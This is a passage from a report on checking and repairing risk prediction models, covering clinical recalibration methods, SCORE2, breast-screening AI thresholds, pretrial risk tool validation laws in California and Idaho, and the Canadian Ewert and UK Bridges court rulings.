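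The damage comes from sampling error. At a base rate of 10%, a sample of 100 contains about ten events, so by the earlier formula its O/E can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Recalibration builds that error into every later prediction. Isotonic regression is more prone to this error because it estimates each step of the staircase from only part of the sample.

In the simulation, the recalibration sample came from the same population as the developer's data, so there was no population change to correct. For models built on 3,000 patients, recalibrating on even 500 patients added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error in most cases. In the real data, fitting a new intercept and slope to 500 local patients cut the error from 20–22 points to 1.4–2.3 for stroke, and from 12–14 to 2.5–3.3 for sepsis. A sample of 100 removed less of the error. Recalibrating on a small local sample is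 therefore worthwhile when the model is badly wrong, but is likely to make a nearly correct model worse. Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients.

A recalibrated model also needs a new test, on people whose data were not used to recalibrate it. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) chose among recalibration methods for their antibiotic-resistance models by how well they performed on the test data, then reported the error on the same data. They conclude that the models still need independent calibration before clinical use. Even passing a second test is weak reassurance. Ebrahim found that about half of the simulated models that failed one calibration test, and passed another after recalibration, were still inadequately calibrated.

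### Refitting and rebuilding

Changing a model's slope adjusts the weight of every input by the same proportion, which can be wrong for some inputs. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives an example from a model of the chance that IVF leads to a birth. Recalibration shrank all the model's coefficients by about a quarter. The coefficient for ICSI, a technique in which staff inject a single sperm into the egg, fell from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting the model put it at −0.006, so the advantage of ICSI had disappeared in the new data.

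Refitting needs enough data to estimate every coefficient, and it discards what the developer learned from a larger sample. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the prostate model to all 278 men, the estimated calibration slope for new patients was 0.86, so the predictions were too extreme. Refitting to only the first 100 men gave a slope of 0.76. The original model had a slope of 1.01 and needed only a new intercept.

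Rebuilding a model takes even more data. Ebrahim counted how often a model built on 3,000 patients had roughly the right average risk, intercept and slope. Logistic regression and two of the foundation models did in 63% to 83% of samples at base rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at a base rate of 3%. Few counties or clinics could expect to build a better-calibrated model from their own records.

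A deployer might instead switch to a model built on a population more like its own. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared six hospitals' records of surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. A model was usually better calibrated at a new hospital when the average outcome there was similar to that at the hospital where it was built. The rank correlations between the difference in average outcomes and the calibration error were 0.74 and 0.80. Checking this difference requires only average outcomes, so it takes little work to do before attempting a repair.

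### Closed testing

Closed testing is a way to choose the mildest repair that the data support. Vergouwe and colleagues start from the most extensive repair and ask whether a milder one would do:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it does not fit the local data significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept. If it is not significantly better, use the new intercept.
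3. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If it is not significantly better, use those. If it is, use the refitted model.

Each step is a likelihood ratio test of whether the gain in fit is larger than the extra re-estimated numbers would produce by chance. For a model with *p* inputs, the refitted model has *p* + 1 extra numbers at step 1, *p* at step 2 and *p* − 1 at step 3. Running the steps in this order keeps the chance of changing a model that needs no change close to the chosen 5%. In simulations, that chance was 5% to 8%, and highest in small samples.

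For the prostate model, the test statistic at step 1 was 326, against about 8 expected by chance, so the model clearly needed some repair. At step 2 the statistic was 7.3, against an expected 7, so the procedure stopped and selected a new intercept as the repair. Separate tests of each repair against the original model would not have shown which one to choose, because all three were significant.

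The choice depends on sample size as well as the model. With all 822 brain-injury patients, the procedure selected refitting, but in most small samples from the same data it selected recalibration or no change. Refitting raised the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85. In a large sample, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to affect any decision, so the deployer should also check whether net benefit improves.

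Deployers can repeat the procedure as new data arrive. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, 12 of 24 quarterly reviews led to no change, three to a new intercept, four to a new intercept and slope, and five to refitting.

### Cardiovascular scores recalibrated by region

Heart disease researchers recalibrate risk models for whole countries at once. In *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, the SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular risk collaboration (2021) built a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk from data on 677,684 people in 13 countries. They sorted European countries into four risk regions by cardiovascular mortality and recalibrated the model for each region using estimated rates of new disease and the local distribution of risk factors, so no country has to follow its own patients for ten years first. Because the method takes local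 risk factors into account, it avoids the double counting that can occur with the simple base-rate formula.

The adjustments are large. For a 50-year-old woman who smokes, with given blood pressure and cholesterol, the predicted risk is 4.2% in a low-risk country and 13.7% in a very high-risk one. For a man with the same readings, the figures are 5.9% and 14.0%. At that age, European risk categories place people below 5% in the lowest group and those at 10% or more in the highest, so the woman's country alone can determine whether she is in the lowest group or the highest.

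Regions are still coarse units for recalibration. SMART2, a score for people who already have cardiovascular disease, uses one multiplier for each of the same four regions. According to *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk*, the multiplier for the moderate-risk region comes from 67,428 patients in SWEDEHEART, a Swedish register. *Beyond SCORE2* (2026), a review focused on Romania, argues that regional recalibration applies a national average to individuals and hides differences within countries.

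*Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm* (Maung, Trichia and colleagues, 2026) tested the moderate-risk version on 1,216 people in Porto, Portugal. The model substantially overestimated risk in the higher categories. Of the 447 people it rated as very high risk, meaning a predicted ten-year risk of at least 10% (7.5% below age 50), 9.0% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. But the evidence is thin. There were only 60 events, which leaves a margin of error of about 28% on the overall ratio of observed to expected events. Average follow-up was 8.8 years, so the study may have missed some events within the ten-year window.

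Recalibration can also leave errors in particular groups. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that an American equation overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay residents of Singapore. In one dataset, recalibration improved the equation for both sexes and all ethnic groups. In another, the recalibrated equation still performed better than the original but misjudged the risk of Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

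### Resetting the threshold in breast screening

When a model is used only for a yes-or-no decision, a deployer can move the threshold instead of changing the probabilities. Both changes can lead to the same decisions. If recalibration multiplies all odds by 0.375, acting on recalibrated risks above 10% selects the same people as acting on the original predictions above about 23%.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google mammography system silently at 12 sites of two London screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They had set each service's threshold on older images, mostly from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks of the trial, which began in late 2023, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.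 The system's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images.

The team raised the thresholds without retraining the model. The system's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, compared with 4.7% for human readers at both. The target was a gap of no more than two percentage points, which the system just met at the first service and missed by more than three points at the second.

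Newer equipment probably contributed. In the earlier images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older machine. A service that uses both machines may therefore need a threshold for each. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate changes, but think substantial changes in imaging may require retraining, which can need a regulator's permission.

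The team chose the new thresholds from recall rates, because cancer outcomes were not yet available. A higher threshold cuts false alarms but can also miss cancers, and the whole trial included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to measure well how many would be missed. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking performance in a single subgroup would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Developers also update commercial mammography models regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. A threshold that suits one version may lead to too many or too few recalls with the next.

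## Pretrial risk tools: laws that require validation on a schedule

California law requires local validation of pretrial risk tools on a recurring schedule. The developer usually sets a tool's points and weights, so a county that finds a fault can do little more than change how it responds to each score, ask for a new version or switch tools.

### What the Public Safety Assessment scores

The most common tool in California is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a US foundation, built it from about 750,000 cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions. Staff fill it in from records, without an interview. Its nine factors cover the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, pending charges, and past convictions, missed hearings and incarceration, but not race or sex.

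The PSA scores a defendant's risk of missing a hearing and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The missed-hearing score depends on only four factors: a pending charge, any earlier conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, and older missed hearings.

Each county then writes its own table that turns the scores into a recommendation. San Francisco's table recommends one of three levels of supervision or advises against release, and some charges override the scores. Judges don't have to follow the recommendation. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) found that judges released people by the first arraignment in 70% of the cases where the table recommended release and in 27% of the cases where it advised against release.

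### California's SB 36, clause by clause

In 2019, the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 36, which added section 1320.35 to the Penal Code. The section applies to any local public agency that chooses to score defendants and passes the results to a court.

To "validate" a tool means to use scientifically accepted methods to measure both how accurately and reliably it assesses the risk of a missed hearing or a new offence, and any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. An earlier draft before the California Legislature counted a tool as validated only if scientific methods had demonstrated that it assessed risk accurately and minimised disparate impact. A later amendment replaced that standard with the word "measure". An agency with a biased tool therefore complies with the law as passed once somebody has measured the bias, whereas it would have been in breach under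 the draft.

**Deadline and cycle.** The first validation was due by 1 January 2021, and further ones at least every three years. The draft had at one stage required a validation every six months. The deadline later moved to 1 July 2021, the date on the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page. (The Council makes policy for the state's courts.)

**Data.** An agency must use its own most recent data or, if none is available, the most recent data from "a similar jurisdiction within California". The law does not define "similar".

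**Publication.** The agency must publish every item in the tool, how staff score each item, how much each item counts, and the validation studies. It must also choose a tool that allows this, which rules out products with secret weights.

The Judicial Council must keep a list of agencies that have met the validation and publication duties. It must also publish an annual report on each tool's predictive accuracy by gender, race and type of offence. Agencies without state funding for their assessments have to supply data for that report only if they receive enough funding to do so.

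The law sets no standard that a tool must meet and no penalty. It does not stop an agency from using a tool that performs badly, or a judge from considering scores from a tool that nobody has validated. Its definition of "validate" also leaves out the county's table of recommendations, although the annual report must include that table. In San Francisco, charge overrides in the table changed the recommendation for 26% of the released defendants, so a study of the scores alone covers only part of what the judge sees.

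### Idaho dropped a test before use

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) was much stricter when introduced. That version barred the state and its counties from using a pretrial algorithm until formal testing had shown it to be "free of bias". The algorithm had to predict equally well for people inside and outside legally protected classes, with balanced error rates.

San Francisco's results suggest that test would have been hard to pass. Skog and Lacoe treated new-arrest scores of 4 or more as high risk. The scale passed their calibration test for race, and rearrest rates among people rated high risk were fairly close, at 63% for Black defendants, 66% for white defendants and 68% for Latinx defendants. But among people who were not arrested again, 46% of Black defendants had been rated high risk, compared with 33% of white and 24% of Latinx defendants.

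There is also a mathematical obstacle. If *p* is a group's base rate, PPV the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, and FNR the share of people with the outcome whom the tool rated low risk, then the false positive rate is:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in both must have different false positive rates. But base rates explain little of the gap in San Francisco. About 57% of Black and 55% of white defendants were arrested again, but the tool rated 54% and 44% of them high risk.

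Opponents of the bill worried that a strict rule on bias would block reforms that rely on these tools to reduce jail populations, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*. The bill's sponsor, Greg Chaney, said he would rather lose the tools than use a biased system. The version that passed, *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), dropped the bias test. It does not require anyone to check a tool, but it opens the data and documents behind the tool to public inspection, auditing and testing, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and bars trade-secret claims over those materials.

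Five years later, the Idaho Supreme Court imposed a duty to validate in *In re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2024). From 1 January 2025, the state's courts may consider only the tools that the Supreme Court has approved, which are the PSA and Virginia's VPRAI. Courts may continue to consider these tools only if they are validated locally within five years and every five years after that.

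Unlike SB 36, this order requires a court to stop considering a tool that has not been validated by the deadline. But it does not define "validated" or set a minimum result, and the first deadline is not until 2030. Like SB 36, it lets a county use a tool for years before testing it. Bannock County, Idaho, for example, planned to start using the PSA in 2023 and to validate it on the first 18 months of data.

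### San Francisco: what the scores meant before and after adoption

San Francisco had tested the PSA before adopting it in May 2016, although no law required it to. Christopher Lowenkamp scored 15,876 old cases from 2010 to 2013 and found that all three scales predicted adequately. Skog and Lacoe then carried out the study SB 36 required, on 9,881 defendants booked between May 2016 and the end of 2019 and released before their cases ended. (Another 3,530 stayed in jail throughout, so their outcomes are unknown.)

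The AUC was 0.63 for missed hearings, 0.62 for new arrests and 0.66 for new violent arrests. The last figure overstates the tool's performance because it is for the underlying violence scale, while the recommendation uses only the yes-or-no flag, which had an AUC of 0.57.

The probabilities had changed far more than the ranking. The table shows the share of released defendants who missed at least one hearing, by PSA score. The New Mexico figures come from *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025).

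| Missed-hearing score | Arnold Ventures' national data | San Francisco, test before use | San Francisco, in use | New Mexico, two districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 27% | 44% | 17% |
| 3 | 20% | 34% | 51% | 27% |
| 4 | 31% | 39% | 60% | 37% |
| 5 | 35% | 44% | 69% | 50% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% | 66% | 52% |

A San Francisco defendant with the lowest score was about as likely to miss a hearing as one who scored 5 in the national data. In San Francisco, 16% of people *without* the violence flag had a new violent arrest, twice the 8% rate among people *with* the flag in the national data. A judge who relied on the developer's figures would have badly underestimated both risks.

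It is unclear why the test before use was so far off. Skog and Lacoe suggest that it scored people too low because it used only local records, which left out their histories in other counties. But that error would have put riskier people at each score and made the earlier failure rates higher, and they were lower. Part of the difference in new arrests arose because the earlier test counted only arrests in San Francisco, while the later one counted arrests anywhere in California. For missed hearings, a change in whom judges released or in how often people came to court seems more likely.

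The study also found miscalibration between groups on all three scales:

- **Missed hearings, by race.** At scores of 2, 3 and 4, Black defendants came to court more often than white defendants with the same score. At a score of 4, 51% of Black and 68% of white defendants missed a hearing.
- **New arrests, by sex.** At scores of 2, 3 and 6, men were arrested again more often than women with the same score.
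- **New violent arrests, by race.** Without the flag, 20% of Black and 13% of white defendants had a new violent arrest. With it, the figure was 36% for both. (The study's text places the difference among flagged defendants, which its own rates contradict.)

Compared with its predictions for white defendants, the tool's predictions overstate Black defendants' risk of missing court but understate the risk of a violent arrest for those with no flag, so no single adjustment would correct both. Policing may account for part of the difference in violent arrests, as it may for any outcome based on arrests.

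Skog and Lacoe concluded that the PSA met the minimum usually expected of such a tool. They advised the county to review the scales with Arnold Ventures, to consider simple measures that help people come to court, and to test any revised version before use and again about a year after. The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, the nonprofit that scores defendants there, responded by asking Arnold Ventures to help make changes. The outcome of that request is unclear.

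### New Mexico: four-fifths of the cases were unusable

New Mexico began using the PSA in Bernalillo County in 2017 and had extended it to 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. The state's court administration commissioned Severson and colleagues at the University of New Mexico to test it outside Bernalillo. They received 53,268 cases from six districts but could use only 10,872, all from two districts.

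The main obstacle was jail records, which researchers need to tell when each defendant was released. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the rest were handwritten or scanned too badly for software to read. Race was missing for 64.6% of the final sample, so the team could not test for racial bias, and the study would have been incomplete under SB 36.

For the cases that remained, the AUC was 0.71 for missed hearings, 0.68 for new arrests and 0.58 for the violence flag. The team reports excluding people who stayed in custody throughout, but its description of the sample lists only 83.4% as released before trial. If the rest were in jail and counted as successes, the failure rates among released people are higher than those in the table above.

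Severson and colleagues recommended that the state keep using the PSA, repeat the study regularly and standardise its jail records. They also wanted judges to receive more information about how uncertain the predictions of violence are.

### One tool, similar rankings, very different rates

Most of the figures below come from Skog and Lacoe's comparison of PSA validations. The last two columns show the share of released defendants who missed a hearing or had a new arrest.

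| Place | AUC, missed hearing | AUC, new arrest | AUC, violent arrest | Missed a hearing | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris County, Texas | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 27% | 17% |
| Lucas County, Ohio | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 25% | 15% |
| San Francisco | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 49% | 55% |
| Kentucky | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 15% | 10% |
| McLean County, Illinois | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 18% | 16% |
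| New Mexico, two districts | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 24% | 20% |
| Los Angeles | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 54% | 49% |

Some of the spread comes from record-keeping, since the Harris and McLean studies counted only arrests in the county. But the Kentucky and San Francisco studies both used statewide arrests and had almost the same AUC for new arrests, even though the arrest rate in San Francisco was more than five times as high. The PSA ranks defendants modestly well nearly everywhere, but the failure rate at a given score differs from place to place. A county could correct much of this without changing the tool by giving judges the local failure rate at each score.

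The R Street Institute (2023), a US think tank, describes the PSA as a fair-to-good predictor across six jurisdictions. Such labels differ between the California and New Mexico studies, although all of them take their benchmarks from the same 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh. AUCs of 0.62 and 0.66 are "fair" and "good" in the California studies, but "poor" and "fair" in New Mexico's. Because the law sets no criterion, each research team in effect chooses its own pass mark after the fact.

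### Small counties and pooled data

California's Judicial Council pooled data from 17 courts in a state-funded pilot programme to try to spare small counties the work of validation. Its first study, which Fresno County has posted as *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), started with 134,253 assessed bookings. Only 23,353 remained after the researchers linked the records and excluded people who were never released or whose cases were still open. Much of the study period fell during the pandemic, when courts closed fewer cases.

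The Council required more than 200 people for a basic validation. For a test of bias, it required at least 1,000 overall and more than 200 in each group. Of the 15 county projects in the data, eight were too small for any validation of their own, including Modoc County, which had four usable cases. Only three (Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Joaquin) were large enough for a test of bias. The 200-person minimum is low for rare outcomes. About 10% of released defendants had a new violent arrest, so 200 people yield about 20 events, and by the formula given earlier the ratio of observed to expected events could be off by half.

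In the pooled data, most of the tools in the study had AUCs that the Judicial Council rates good to excellent. But Los Angeles supplied 13,247 of the 14,849 PSA cases, or 89%, while rural Calaveras County supplied 63. Calaveras County Probation's *SB 36 Pretrial Release* page nevertheless refers readers to the Council's website for its validation studies. The law permits data from a "similar jurisdiction", but a local validation is supposed to show whether Los Angeles is similar to Calaveras.

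In the pooled results, Black defendants with middle and high PSA scores had fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same scores. When the Council looked at counties separately, it found this pattern in one large county but not in another. A small county therefore cannot tell from the pooled study whether the pattern applies to it.

### Who complies, who pays and what changes

No statewide compliance rate seems to be available, although the list that SB 36 orders the Judicial Council to keep would be the natural way to measure compliance. The validation studies on the Council's SB 36 page cover tools in the pilot courts, which are 17 of the state's 58. Counties' efforts vary widely. Los Angeles County (2021) published its own study on time. Sacramento County Probation (2022) finished a second validation within about a year of the first deadline. Siskiyou County's *SB36 Pretrial Compliance*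 page still gives the original deadline of January 2021.

Public money pays for much of this work. California's 2019 budget set aside $75 million for the pilot programme and allowed some of it to be spent on helping courts validate their tools. Universities often do the analysis, though independence from the developer can be hard to arrange. The California Policy Lab at the University of California did San Francisco's study, and the lab receives general funding from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the tool. The lab did not seek the foundation's support for this study and conducted it without the foundation's input.

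There is little evidence that validation changes anything. The San Francisco study led to a request for help, the New Mexico study recommended continued use, and the pooled California study recommended further research. SB 36 also required the Judicial Council to recommend, by July 2022, ways to reduce bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) came out about six months late, and the law does not require any county to act on it.

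No documented case shows a bad local result leading a county to drop its tool, though some counties may have adjusted their recommendation tables after a validation without announcing it. Counties do change tools, but apparently for other reasons. Santa Barbara moved from the VPRAI to its revised version during the pilot, before the pooled results came out. Alameda used the revised VPRAI in the 2021 study, but a later report by the Judicial Council of California (2024) lists it under the PSA. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), 37 of the 58 counties now use the PSA or are moving to it. They say they chose it because it relies on data collected at booking, needs no interview and takes less staff time.

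### What critics and defenders disagree about

Civil rights groups object to the tools and to how little anyone tests them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* argues that the tools make the justice system look more impartial than it is. It calls for independent data scientists to revalidate them regularly wherever courts still use them. Koepke, in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, argued on behalf of several such groups that the state's proposed court rules on risk tools needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible.

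Defenders compare the tools with the alternatives, a judge's unaided impression and money bail. The Judicial Council's 2026 report cites research showing that validated tools can predict risk better than people do on their own. On that view, even a tool with an AUC of 0.63 is worth using, and banning imperfect tools could leave more people in jail because they cannot afford bail.

The validations SB 36 requires do little to settle this. They use arrest data without testing its accuracy, and they do not compare the tool with judges, a comparison Skog and Lacoe describe as often outside the scope of such studies. The law requires the Council to publish how often judges depart from the tool's recommendation, but that figure does not show whether the judge or the tool was right.

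The case for repeating the tests is stronger because conditions in the courts keep changing. Among people supervised by San Francisco's pretrial nonprofit, the appearance rate rose from 69% to 76% during the pandemic, when many hearings took place online. By 2025, 53 California counties were sending defendants reminders of their court dates. If reminders work, failure rates measured in 2019 will overstate the risk of current defendants. Under a three-year cycle, a county can keep using the old figures until its next validation is due.

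## Prisons and police: courts that found a duty to check

A duty to validate a tool can exist even if no statute mentions validation. The Supreme Court of Canada derived one from a law about accurate information, and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales from a law about equality. Unlike California's SB 36, neither law sets a date for a test, and in both cases the duty had no effect until somebody sued.

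### Ewert: a duty of accuracy that covers predictions

Jeffrey Ewert is serving two life sentences in Canadian federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. He is Métis, a member of one of Canada's three recognised Indigenous peoples. In April 2000 he began to complain that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the prisons, was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people.

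Ewert's case eventually covered five tools. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathy, and assessors also use it to predict reoffending. The VRAG and SORAG predict violent reoffending, Static-99 predicts sexual and violent reoffending, and the VRS-SO predicts sexual reoffending. Staff had considered scores from some of these tools when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

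Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the government's argument that this was a rule about record-keeping, which the service obeys if it copies the right score into the file.

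Justice Richard Wagner wrote for the majority that "any information" includes a finding that a prisoner is a psychopath or likely to reoffend. He noted that Parliament listed specific kinds of information when it wanted to limit a nearby section to them. The government also objected that a prediction tool is never accurate or inaccurate, only more or less valid. Wagner answered that the duty then means relying on scores that predict risk strongly, not on scores that predict it poorly. The government had defended the tools as objective, and Wagner considered this another reason to check them. A faulty tool could also understate a prisoner's risk and endanger the public.

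The ruling on what Ewert had to prove probably matters most for other deployers. The Federal Court of Appeal had required him to show that the tools were likely to give false results. He could not, because nobody had done the research. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that some cultural bias was more likely than not, but that it could be tolerable or severe. The Supreme Court held that Ewert had to prove that the service had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the tools were accurate, not that they were inaccurate. In practice, this may require pointing to some reason to doubt the tools.

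The evidence on that question was strong. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It told Ewert it would get an independent opinion but never did. It had tested some other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them, so it knew how to do such research. The Act also directs the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people.

Ewert won his claim under the Act because of the lack of research, but for the same reason he could not prove his claims under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. To show that the tools infringed his liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk, and a tool can have that connection even if it may be less accurate for a group. To win on equality, he needed evidence that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners'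 risk.

Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté dissented in part. They read "information" as facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record, because the next subsection lets prisoners correct errors in such facts and the same word should mean the same thing in both. They also asked how valid a tool must be to count as accurate, and whether the service would have to test it separately on Métis prisoners, women, or people who live on reserves.

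The majority did not answer those questions. If the service wants to keep using the tools, it must at least research whether, and how much, they perform differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it may have to qualify, change or stop its use of them. The court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), puts the duty more strongly than the judgment does, stating that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

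Ewert received a declaration, a formal statement that the service had broken the law. It set no deadline and did not forbid using any tool. The trial judge had barred the service from using the five tools' results on Ewert, and planned to extend the ban to other Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed that the tools were reliable. The Supreme Court did not restore that order. Past decisions about Ewert also stood, and he would have to start a new case to challenge any of them.

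### What the research found after the ruling

In *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, Lee, Hanson and Blais tested Static-99R, which is a revised version of one of the five tools, and the related Static-2002R. They combined five Canadian samples of men convicted of sexual crimes, 653 of them Indigenous and 1,560 White. The authorities had already identified all of these men as high-risk or high-need. The table shows how well each tool distinguished the men who committed another sexual offence from those who did not.

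| Tool and follow-up | Indigenous men | AUC, Indigenous men (95% interval) | AUC, White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, 5 years | 599 | 0.61 (0.55 to 0.67) | 0.70 |
| Static-99R, 10 years | 375 | 0.66 (0.60 to 0.72) | 0.72 |
| Static-2002R, 5 years | 173 | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.69 |
| Static-2002R, 10 years | 101 | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.74) | 0.72 |

Public Safety Canada's summary of the study concludes that there is now enough evidence to use Static-99R for Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R, though the difference between the tools is less clear than this suggests. Static-99R at five years and Static-2002R at ten years have the same AUC, 0.61. Only the first is statistically distinguishable from guessing, because its sample is six times as large. In the smaller sample, 26 of the 101 men reoffended. An earlier study also found that Static-2002R worked poorly for Indigenous men, but it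 used many of the same people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be due to chance, but still advise extreme caution with Static-2002R.

The summary also reports "no evidence of cultural bias" in Static-99R, which is too generous. At a score of 2, an estimated 10.2% of Indigenous men and 5.7% of White men reoffended within five years. The tool's published figure for high-risk groups is 11.3%, which is close to the rate for Indigenous men but about twice the rate for White men. Over ten years, the published figure is 19.2%, while the observed rates were about 12% for Indigenous men and 10% for White men. The ten-year shortfall among Indigenous men narrowly missed statistical significance, so the finding that the tool is well calibrated for them depends partly on the small number of Indigenous men in the study.

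Some risk factors also predicted reoffending differently in the two groups. Older White men were less likely to reoffend than younger ones, but age made no detectable difference among Indigenous men. Hanson helped create both tools, although the government owns the copyright and none of the researchers receives royalties.

The prison service did not promptly check all its tools after the ruling. The Custody Rating Scale, which was not among the five tools Ewert challenged, helps staff choose a new prisoner's security level. People who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible. According to the Government of Canada's *Systemic Barriers*, a summary of the Auditor General's 2022 audit, the service had not validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. It placed Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at twice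 the rate of other prisoners, and Indigenous women at more than three times the rate of non-Indigenous women. The auditors recommended a review with outside experts.

The service's researchers then tested the scale on several groups, including Indigenous men, Indigenous women and Black men, with advice from a panel of outside academics. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that the scale had predictive validity at intake in all groups. The overview gives no AUCs or calibration figures, and "predictive validity" can mean little more than that a tool predicts better than chance. This finding also does not explain the gap in placements, because staff can override the scale.

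*Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 91 studies of 22 tools and covering 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others. Most tools predicted moderately well for Indigenous people, but often significantly less well than for White people, especially when they relied on fixed facts such as criminal history. The Yellowhead Institute (2024), a First Nations-led research centre in Toronto, criticises existing tools for the same gap.

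Two of the tools Ewert challenged, the PCL-R and the VRS-SO, were among those with the strongest predictions and the smallest differences between groups. The two weakest were the Static Factors Assessment and the Dynamic Factors Identification and Analysis-Revised, which the prison service uses but Ewert had not challenged. A lawsuit covers the tools the claimant knows about, and these may not be the worst. The review acknowledges as a weakness that some of the researchers behind the studies also helped write the tools. Olver, for example, co-wrote the VRS-SO.

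Ewert also prompted research outside the federal system. Quebec runs its own prisons for people serving less than two years, and the federal Act does not apply there. Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools*, tested the province's current tool, the ORAC-PCQ, on 20,517 men, 1,168 of them Indigenous. The AUC was 0.72 for Indigenous men and 0.77 for others, a statistically significant difference. The LS/CMI, the tool it replaced, had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.73, and the difference was not significant.

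Assessors also recorded some items more often for one group than for the other among men with the same overall level of risk. Nine of the ORAC-PCQ's 24 scored items showed a moderate or large difference, the largest being for alcohol abuse, which assessors recorded more often for Indigenous men. An item can differ in this way because it is biased or because the groups' lives really differ, and the statistics cannot separate the two.

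Giguère and colleagues suggest that Quebec could change the score cut-offs for Indigenous men so that fewer end up in high-risk categories. They measured discrimination but not calibration. Quebec would need to check calibration to tell whether new cut-offs made the categories more or less accurate.

### Bridges: a police force must check what it buys

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. A camera scanned passers-by, software from the Japanese company NEC compared their faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, and an officer usually reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the force scanned about 500,000 faces at about 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near the cameras twice, sued the force with support from the campaign group Liberty.

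In the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, one of Bridges's arguments relied on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. Section 149 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and does not mention software or testing. The judgment traces the duty to the inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Before then, a public body was liable only if somebody proved that it had acted unlawfully. The new duty required it to look for problems in its own practices.

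The lower court dismissed the claim in 2019. It saw no specific reason to assume that the software worked less well for women or ethnic minorities, and it noted that an officer checked the matches. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that part of the decision in August 2020. It held that the police should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though there was no clear evidence that it was. In the slides *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, concludes that a public body cannot meet the duty by relying on a lack of evidence.

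NEC's witness said that the training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Bridges's expert could not say whether the system discriminated, because NEC treated the training data as commercially confidential and would not disclose it. The court accepted that a company might have good reasons for secrecy, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to NEC.

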